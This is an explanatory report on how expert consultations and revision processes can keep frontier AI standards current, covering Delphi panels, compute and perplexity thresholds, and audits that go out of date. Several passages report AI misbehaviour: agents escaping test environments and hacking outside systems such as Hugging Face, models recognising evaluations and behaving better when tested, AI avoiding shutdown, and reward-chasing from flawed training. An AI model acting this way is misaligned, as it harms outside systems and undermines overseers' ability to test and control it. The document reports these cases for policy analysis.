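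Saeri and colleagues give three versions of their rule. The 60% figure comes from the methods section. The supplement gives 50%, and under that threshold Panel B would also reach consensus. The chart notes mention only the 90% condition, which all three panels meet, so a reader looking at a chart can't tell which of the marked items would pass the strictest version. Organisers should choose one version before the first round and publish it.

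The panel agreed most at the top of the scale. In the ratings of how vulnerable each group was, 81% of the items with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". The 90% condition is harder to meet at the top, where only ratings of 4 and 5 count, than in the middle, where 2, 3 and 4 all do. But experts who would have gone higher than 5 had to choose 5, which makes it easier to get 60% of them on the same number. I would not read much into the exact gap, though it seems plausible that experts agree more easily on who is badly exposed than on who is somewhat exposed.

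Saeri and colleagues think the panel's disagreements over vulnerability were mostly about facts and its disagreements over responsibility mostly about values. Better evidence is unlikely to settle who ought to pay for reducing a risk, just as it is unlikely to settle the demands in written comments. The organisers should therefore be more suspicious if the ratings of responsibility converge than if the ratings of vulnerability do.

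### Mapping disagreement with a Policy Delphi

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi, a variant for questions that have no single correct answer. The organisers look for the full range of options and the reasons people disagree about them. They recruit a deliberately mixed panel and can count a clear account of the dispute as a success.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on the future of European AI governance, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Two of the respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

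The organisers asked separately how desirable and how likely various developments were, and the answers often differed widely. For example, 86% of respondents thought it desirable to have robust global institutions for AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. If the organisers had asked only whether people supported the idea, they would have missed this pessimism.

In the result that matters most for standards, 80% of second-round respondents disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The panel was small, so this was about 16 people, at most one of whom worked in industry.

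The statement also combines several ideas, so someone who likes codes of practice but wants a regulator to enforce them might well disagree with it. An organiser who wants experts' views on codes should ask about codes alone. Other answers suggest that the panel did not oppose standards in general. Just over half thought that working with industry on standards was important for keeping the AI Act up to date, and cooperation on standards through bodies such as ISO ranked narrowly ahead of the other forums for global cooperation.

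The form of a question also affected the answers. Many respondents praised citizen participation in their comments, but it came last when they had to rank the priorities for AI governance. Some complained that ranking was difficult because they would have ranked several options equally, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round.

Ojanen and colleagues' study cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. They mentioned some general findings from the first round in the second questionnaire, but did not show the panel the full results. They also moved on to more specific policy options, so most second-round answers could not be compared with earlier ones. Ten people left the panel between rounds and seven joined. They saw no systematic difference between new and returning respondents, but this compares two groups at one time and does not track how either group's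 views developed.

Ojanen and colleagues made these choices deliberately because they wanted as many perspectives as possible, and newcomers could not have revised answers they had never given. This is a sensible way to map a debate, but the 80% is not evidence that experts came to reject self-regulation after hearing the arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve disputes that a Delphi study leaves open. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether this works for AI risk, but that evidence is not very encouraging.

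They recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Half were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The other half were experts concerned about AI, recommended by staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

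| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each side moved by a fifth of its starting figure, and the gap between them narrowed from 24.9 to about 19.9 percentage points. Almost all of the narrowing came from the concerned group.

Even this overstates how far the participants persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The medians alone would have suggested that the sceptics had persuaded them.

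Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. They also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that AI systems could act autonomously and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents.

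The groups were much closer on a broader question. When asked about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Drafters stuck on one wording could also try a broader question, since people who cannot agree on a narrow question may already agree on a wider one that is enough to justify a rule.

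Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. It can be reasonable to follow people whose judgment you trust when they have all changed their minds, because they may have seen good evidence that you haven't, though this crux could also reflect conformity.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they strongly disagreed, so members of an ordinary panel might change their minds more easily. Small changes are also common when researchers test rival theories together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars in such projects described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but they often gained a more detailed view of when each theory applied.

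### Bringing AI models into the rounds

Experts can also revise a draft because they have seen it fail. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built *PolicyPad*, a tool for writing rules about how an AI model should behave. These rules are instructions for a model rather than a standard for companies, but the drafting process is similar.

Feng and colleagues began by observing 19 workshops in which nine mental health experts, working with OpenAI, drafted rules for answering users' questions about mental health. The experts kept looking for ways to test their rules on realistic cases. In PolicyPad, a small group writes the rules in a shared document, and each member has a private panel to test how a model responds under the current draft. If the model gives a poor answer, the member can copy it into the document for the others to discuss.

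Feng and colleagues tried PolicyPad with 22 experts in mental health and law, who worked in eight groups. Compared with a baseline, it led to rules that were more novel relative to existing ones, including those published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some, for instance, told the model more specifically when to defer to a human expert. A novel rule isn't necessarily better, but if an expert rewrites a rule just after watching the model give dangerous advice, the reason for the change is fairly clear and doesn't depend on what the majority thinks. Drafters of a reporting standard could get a similar benefit by asking two companies to apply the draft to an old accident before the next round.

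Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents hold the discussion. Each agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate agent redrafts the policy in response to what the others said.

Anthis and colleagues first tested this on simulated people, in 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. To get some lasting disagreement, the researchers had to ask them to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. An organiser who saw only the first results might have mistaken them for a remarkable consensus.

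They then ran nearly 6,000 budget discussions to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured how closely the final budget matched what the agent's simulated person had wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If the person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40, so the score is 80.

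Agents did better when they were told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative, when they stated their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later in the round. Instructions to argue more logically made no significant difference. So the draft changed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the arguments. A Delphi study has no speaking order, but its organisers should still check whether long comments take up most of the summary.

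In the last experiment, 746 people in the US tried three processes. They discussed a budget directly with four AI agents, had an agent represent them, or gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy. They were happiest with direct discussion, which scored 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for representation and 6.1 for the single model. Their own budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation.

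The difference between those two figures is statistically significant but small, and neither shows how much people learned. Anthis and colleagues had no group that simply stated its preferences twice. People who divide a budget on the spot will probably divide it a little differently the next time, and because the measure counts movement in any direction, this variation raises the average. The participants also never talked to one another, so anything they learned did not come from other people.

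### Conformity, dropout and learning

Panel B in the invented example fell just short of consensus, with 28 of its 50 experts on the median of 5. If three of those who chose 4 switch to 5 in the next round, 31 experts (62%) will be on the median and the panel will have a consensus. The three may have switched because they read a convincing account of how new tools made a model more dangerous, or because they saw the histogram and did not want to be in the minority.

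The panel can also reach consensus without anyone changing an answer. Suppose ten people drop out, about the same proportion as in Saeri and colleagues' study, and eight of them had chosen 4, one had chosen 3 and one had chosen 2. Of the 40 who remain, 28 (70%) chose the median and 38 (95%) are within one point of it. This is a concern because people who find themselves outvoted may well be more likely to leave.

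Dropout is the easier problem to deal with. The organisers can give each panellist a code, link their answers across rounds and report changes only for people who stayed. They should also compare the first-round answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. If most of those who left had disagreed with the majority, part of the consensus exists only because they left.

Conformity is harder to detect. Organisers have a few options:

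- They can ask everyone who changes an answer to say why. This is how Rosenberg and colleagues found out about the effect of GPT-4's release. People don't always know their own reasons, though, and few will admit to following the crowd.
- They can randomly show half the panel only the histogram and the other half only the written reasons. If the histogram alone moves people just as far, the arguments probably weren't doing much. With 25 people in each half, only a large difference would mean anything.
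- They can ask the question again a month or two later, without showing the group's answers. Someone who was persuaded should still hold the new view and be able to explain it.
- They can ask a comparison group the same questions twice with no feedback, to see how much answers drift by themselves.

Even a panel that passes all these checks may not have achieved social learning, which has to spread beyond the people who took part. Anonymity makes this harder, because a panellist cannot contact the person whose comment changed their mind. Saeri and colleagues listed many of their panellists as co-authors after the study, so those experts can at least find one another.

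## When AI changes between rounds

An expert may give a different answer in the second round of a consultation because they changed their mind, or because the models changed while the organisers were writing up the first round. Drafters can mostly ignore the second possibility when their subject is stable. The people who negotiated the 1994 US rule on drinking water could add each new measurement to the old ones, because chlorine reacts with river water in much the same way every year. With frontier AI, a laboratory can report a correct result in November that no longer describes any model people use by March.

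Because AI changes between rounds, drafters have to correct their mistakes and also replace findings that were accurate at the time but are now out of date. They can discover a mistake through a good argument, but they need new measurements to replace those findings.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In the early 1980s the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is difficult and expensive. Ojanen and colleagues, who ran the Policy Delphi on European AI governance, suggest that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, because many of the risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed the systems widely.

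The pacing problem is that laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. Faster drafting would help with that, but it would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A legislature that could pass an AI law in a week would still have to guess at harms nobody had seen, and it would have less evidence because it acted sooner.

The usual response is to write rules about values or outcomes, which go out of date more slowly than rules about techniques. A requirement to keep the risk of serious cyberattacks acceptably low can still work after developers change how they build models, while a requirement to remove five kinds of training data may not. Ojanen and colleagues call this approach technology neutrality and describe it as a primary tool for "future-proofing" EU law. The European Commission's guidance on good regulation also favours less detailed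 measures, so that laws don't lock in one technical solution.

This is sensible, but an outcome clause goes out of date slowly partly because it leaves others to decide what "acceptably low" means for next month's model and which test would show it. Those decisions will go out of date as quickly as any other technical rule. Broad wording can also omit things, as the original proposal for the AI Act omitted general-purpose models.

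The experts on Ojanen and colleagues' panel thought that future-proof regulation would depend more on how a law is implemented and enforced than on its original scope or technical details. Officials who apply a clause to real models every month are likely to notice when it stops working, although they cannot update it through enforcement.

### Falling training costs

Drafters may choose a sensible quantity and find that the right number keeps moving. Compute thresholds have this problem because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then modelled a model's capability C as

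C = k log F + b

where F is the amount of training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at about 0.168 from three families of Llama models. Within each family the training recipe was the same, so they could isolate the effect of compute. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted only to match last year's capability could therefore divide the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

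At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 3.3-fold during the eight months between the first draft of the EU code and the final text. Over two years it would fall 36-fold. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations. A capability that needed that much compute when the Act came into force in August 2024 would have needed about 2.8 × 10^23 operations by August 2026, when enforcement for new models began.

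These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, and the upper end would mean a nearly 14-fold improvement over eight months and a 2,500-fold improvement over two years. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this in detail. But even a threefold yearly improvement would cut the compute needed for a given capability to a ninth in two years.

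Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on the rule's purpose. To keep covering every model with a given dangerous capability, officials would have to lower it as training became more efficient. If the rule is meant to cover only the few leading models, they might have to raise it as companies spent more on training. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold, but a model does not become safer because a rival has built a better one. An organiser who asks only whether 10^25 is still the right number will get answers based on different purposes, and should ask about the purpose separately.

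### Reasoning models and the limits of compute

A better number does not help if the drafters are measuring the wrong thing, and this began to happen while the EU experts were drafting their code. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers, so a company can improve the answers by using more compute after training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, five days after written comments on the code's second draft were due, so respondents could not have taken it into account.

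Training compute was also becoming harder to count. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes how smaller models kept catching up with larger predecessors that year. Google said that its small Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing Opus. If so, Sonnet's training compute depends on whether one includes the compute used to train Opus, and that choice could determine whether a model exceeds a threshold.

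Bommasani and colleagues compared compute with other ways of deciding which developers a rule should cover:

| Basis for the threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Can spare small firms | Small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Misses compute spent after training and says little about how people use the model |
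| The model itself | Results on tests of cyberattack skills | Close to the risk of misuse | Known only after development, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's effects | Number of commercial users | Close to the actual harm | Known only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

They concluded that policymakers should not use training compute alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as a quick first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They also wanted policymakers to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value.

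The table shows why compute has lasted despite its faults. Replacing it with test results would make a rule more accurate, because they are a better guide to danger, but they arrive too late to trigger any duty that should apply during training.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, attributes the statement to co-founder Sam McCandlish. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the same figure that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

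When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, it described the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point. McCandlish said the company had recommended 10^25 since June 2026 because the higher threshold could miss capable models. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believed it trained its models more efficiently, though he acknowledged that he could not see other developers' figures. A company that argues for a stricter rule on itself deserves some extra credence, but Anthropic also benefits from being seen as more efficient.

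### Audits that go out of date

Drafters also rely on tests of particular models, which companies change or withdraw whenever they like. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how long one kind of test result stays accurate. The study covers fairness rather than dangerous capabilities, but safety tests face the same difficulty when a company runs the model on its own servers.

Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each study the business pitch stayed the same, and the founders differed only in name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. Facchini repeated it a year later and again five weeks after that, with newer models added, for a total of 248,400 queries.

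By the second audit, two of the original models had been retired and a hosting service had withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name and version date and was asked the same questions, but its pattern of bias had changed. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities was about a fifth weaker. A joint test of nine kinds of bias found a difference that chance would rarely produce, but no single bias changed clearly under the strictest test. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it was run.

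Newer models sometimes showed the same bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model backed founders from elite universities about 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. The 2026 model backed them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on the old result would have checked the size of the investments and missed most of the bias.

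One finding that did last was the models' bias towards founders from elite universities, which appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five companies and 13 months. Drafters can base a standard on findings that hold for many models, such as the existence of this bias, and put the exact figures in an annex that somebody updates.

New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. Facchini proposes that auditors repeat the test when the model changes rather than on a fixed date. This would require companies to announce changes and attach a version record to every answer. Companies now promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, although their stated period was six.

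As a simpler precaution, the organiser of a consultation can ask respondents for the model version, date and settings behind every test result. The GPT-4.1 case shows that these details may not be enough, so the organiser should also keep a few important tests and rerun them before publishing the next draft.

A test can also lose its value if newer models recognise that they are being tested, because they may then behave better than they would with real users. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations and current auditing methods to become less reliable. Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned that models' growing awareness of evaluation makes this apparent improvement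 harder to interpret.

Other tests become too easy. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long the tasks a model can complete would take a skilled person. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so the test could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. If a standard had imposed extra duties on models above 40 hours, nobody could have said whether this one was covered.

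### Risks inside the developers' own testing

Under the EU code, a company's report on a model is due when it releases the model. That is too late for incidents that begin in developers' own tests, as several of the most serious in 2026 did, though the timing makes sense if most of the danger comes from customers. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* traces much of the year's public alarm to a July hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and connects the incident with OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. IT之家 reported McCandlish as saying that the Hugging Face incident also fell outside a rule based only on a 10^26 compute threshold.

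It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). By then, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, which suggests that officials think they have a case.

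Both sides can find support in the text. The same paragraph excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is certainly acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that description well. The exemption is also weaker for a model already on the market, even if the company was using it in an internal test. An investigation may settle some of this, but drafters of the next standard can avoid the same argument by stating whether a duty applies to internal testing.

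Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Kaplan has suggested that companies wait before using a new frontier model to help develop its successor. Both ideas would move the checks closer to where the incidents began. They would also require testing unfinished models, which is less informative, and companies would probably have to show outsiders some of their most closely guarded work.

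An organiser who accepts that the risk has moved from release to internal testing may need new participants too. The list for a consultation on release rules will include the people who write safety reports and the businesses that buy models. A consultation on internal testing rules also needs the engineers who build test environments, and people from sites such as Hugging Face whose systems an escaped agent might reach.

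### A simple model of the gap

AI keeps changing between consultations, and a small calculation shows when it helps to hold them as often as possible. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate any real standard.

Suppose the gap between a standard and current AI grows by d each month. The drafters hold a round every T months, and each round closes a share k of the gap. If the gap just before a round is G, the drafters close kG of it, and by the next round AI has moved on by dT. Eventually the two amounts balance, so that kG = dT and

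G = dT/k

The table gives the gap in months of drift, so a gap of 6 means the standard is behind by six months' worth of change.

| Schedule | Months between rounds (T) | Share closed (k) | Gap before each round | Gap after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thorough round every two years | 24 | 0.5 | 48 | 24 |
| A thorough round every quarter | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| A hurried round every quarter | 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 27 |

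Thorough quarterly rounds do far better than thorough rounds every two years. If the drafters hurry and close only a tenth of the gap each quarter, most of that advantage disappears, but the quarterly schedule still does better unless they close less than a sixteenth.

Hurried rounds can also look better at first than they turn out to be, so early reviewers might judge them a success. A standard that starts with no gap and has hurried quarterly rounds would be only about 10 months behind at the end of its first year, but the gap would then keep widening towards 30 months.

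T and k are separate choices in the model, but in practice a shorter T tends to reduce k, because respondents need time to run tests and drafters need time to read the answers. The EU code's drafters were already short of time with three weeks for their second draft. Small civil society groups would be the first to drop out of a quarterly schedule, and the drafters would lose their evidence. It may be better to check a few numbers and tests briefly and often, and to hold a full consultation less often.

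### When the drift speeds up

The model also assumes that d stays constant, but recent evidence suggests it does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. The change came in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

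METR found a further increase in the pace of AI progress when it investigated Anthropic in late 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

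If d doubles, so does every gap in the table. Drafters on the two-year schedule would then have to close the whole gap in every round just to stay 48 of the old months behind. Setting a schedule by these estimates would be unwise, though. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. A sudden jump in the measurements is a good reason to look again before the next planned round, but it may be noise.

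Drafters who cannot revise a standard often could try to write it for the AI they expect in two years, but forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

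Todd's own forecast was also too low, although he expected faster progress than most people. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

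Revenue and mathematics scores do not measure danger, and these results cover only one 18-month period of unusually quick progress. Forecasters may overcorrect next time. Even so, the results count against giving sceptical forecasts on an expert panel extra weight just because the forecasters have good records on other subjects. They also favour tying duties to what a model can do rather than to a date. If a standard requires tighter security once a model passes a certain test, its drafters don't have to predict when that will happen.

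### When the gap has no single size

The formula stops working when the relevant quantity changes, because it treats the gap as one distance that drafters can shorten. Suppose a standard sets a threshold for training compute, and the drafters update it perfectly every quarter. On that measure, k is 1 and the gap never exceeds three months. If companies then start to get most of their improvements from reasoning, which the threshold does not count, the standard falls further behind each month even though the drafters' calculation shows that it is nearly up to date. More frequent rounds won't help unless someone uses one to ask whether compute is still the right thing to measure.

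Even without such a change, the size of the gap depends partly on convention. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. So nobody can say precisely that a round has closed half the gap. The formula is still useful for comparing schedules, but officials should not report its results as measurements.

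*Governing Hyperobjects*, an article in the Network Law Review, makes a more radical objection. It compares AI with global warming and the internet as something so large and widely distributed that nobody can see it whole or control it from outside. It concludes that conventional regulation cannot contain AI, and proposes rules built into software instead. But it concedes that regulation can still target particular AI systems. Most frontier AI standards deal with identifiable models and the companies that make them, so the objection applies less to these standards than to attempts to manage AI's effects on society as a whole.

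### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring a different quantity, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Companies train a model to predict text in a stage called pretraining, before they teach it to reason or to act as an assistant. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

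Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models, which competitors had rarely done for theirs. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

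Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the loss falls even when the compute does not rise, so a limit on loss would not need constant adjustment for efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Perplexity also avoids the problem of tests becoming too easy, because models can keep getting better at predicting text long after they have mastered a benchmark.

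Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses. Companies measure loss on different data, it does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. Loss also does not capture reasoning, which can greatly increase what a model can do without changing its loss.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家 reports the figures he used to compare OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

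| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference in capability comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan here. As thezvi points out, they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart.

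Kaplan also worried that companies might respond to a limit by manipulating the measure, or by leaving pretraining alone and doing more reinforcement learning. If the rewards in that training were badly designed, models might learn to chase high scores or pursue the wrong goals. He preferred a combination that included capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies.

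The two positions are closer than they first appear. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses reasoning, and his proposal mentioned other measurements from the start. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, which OpenAI had not proposed. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give loss in the combination, and whether a limit on loss would push companies towards riskier methods.

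The exchange took weeks, much less than a formal consultation round, and each company published data it would normally have kept secret. But outsiders cannot easily check either company's figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. A standards body could ask both companies to run their models on the same hidden texts and report the loss per character, since their models divide text into pieces differently. That would remove two of the obstacles to comparison, though o3 would still look no more capable than GPT-4o.

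## Revising a standard after it is adopted

When officials adopt a standard, the drafters usually disband and most respondents go back to other work. The models keep changing, so the standard will start to become outdated unless somebody has the job of revising it. The adopted text should specify who has that job, when they must act and how much they can change.

Suppose officials have adopted the clause in the invented example, and developers must now test a model before release and again whenever the tools around it change substantially. There are five main ways to keep that clause open:

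| Method | In the invented example | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The drafters reconsider the clause every July | Everyone can plan for it | The date may come too late, or before there is anything new to learn |
| Trigger tied to an event | They reopen it if a model breaks into an outsider's computers during a test | It responds to what has happened | People argue about whether the event counts, and the drafters may have to work in the middle of a scare |
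| Delegated power to amend a number | An agency can change the test score that counts as dangerous | It needs no new law | It cannot fix a rule that measures the wrong thing |
| Continuing talks with signatories | Developers and the agency work out what "substantially" means | It draws on everyday experience | Outsiders are absent, and the meaning can change while the text stays the same |
| Feedback from supervision | The agency asks every developer how it retests, and finds that some never do | It shows what companies do in practice | It needs skilled staff, and most of the answers stay confidential |

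Drafters can require updates both after certain events and on a fixed schedule. Under the EU code's safety chapter, for example, a signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Scheduled updates catch slow changes that no single event would reveal.

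### Two theories of planned revision

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety rules in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010). They use "planned adaptation" (also called "planned adaptive regulation") for programmes in which regulators both commit in advance to revisit a rule and work to produce the knowledge they will need when they do. They found few such programmes.

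US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limit on fine particles in the air every five years, and the government has paid for a good deal of research on their health effects. Even so, the agency has often missed the deadline, and in the 1990s a court had to order it to finish a review. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Because the investigators did not write the rules, they have less reason to defend them.

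A review date alone therefore meets only half of the definition. The 1994 agreement on drinking water met both halves.

The second theory is experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed largely from studying how the EU makes policy. It works as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress.
2. The local bodies pursue the goals in whatever way they think best.
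3. They report their results, and their peers compare the different approaches.
4. Everyone uses the comparison to revise the goals and the measures.

Sabel and Zeitlin expect this to work when nobody knows the best solution and no participant can impose one. It often also needs a "penalty default", an alternative unpleasant enough to make people prefer cooperation.

The EU code fits this description fairly well. The AI Act sets broad duties, and companies write their own safety frameworks and report to the AI Office. Providers that do not sign the code face a mild penalty default. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

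The third step is the weak one for frontier AI standards. Sabel and Zeitlin had in mind policies that more than two dozen EU member states were carrying out at once, with governments that could look at one another's results. There are few frontier developers, they compete with one another, and they keep much of their safety work secret.

### What constant revision costs

Companies need time to build tests and hire people to run them, so they have a reason to wait if a requirement may change next quarter. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, cite surveys and studies that link uncertainty about AI rules to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. They still argue that some uncertainty is necessary, because companies and officials learn by working out together what an abstract requirement means in practice, and that learning stops if officials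 settle the meaning too early.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want the uncertainty to stay "within reasonable bounds", but they do not say how a regulator would identify those bounds. A large developer can also handle far more uncertainty than a small one, since it can prepare for two versions of a rule at once.

Frequent revision also favours whoever can attend every meeting. Companies' full-time specialists will miss few, but a campaign group with one person working on AI will miss many, even if the meetings are all open to everyone.

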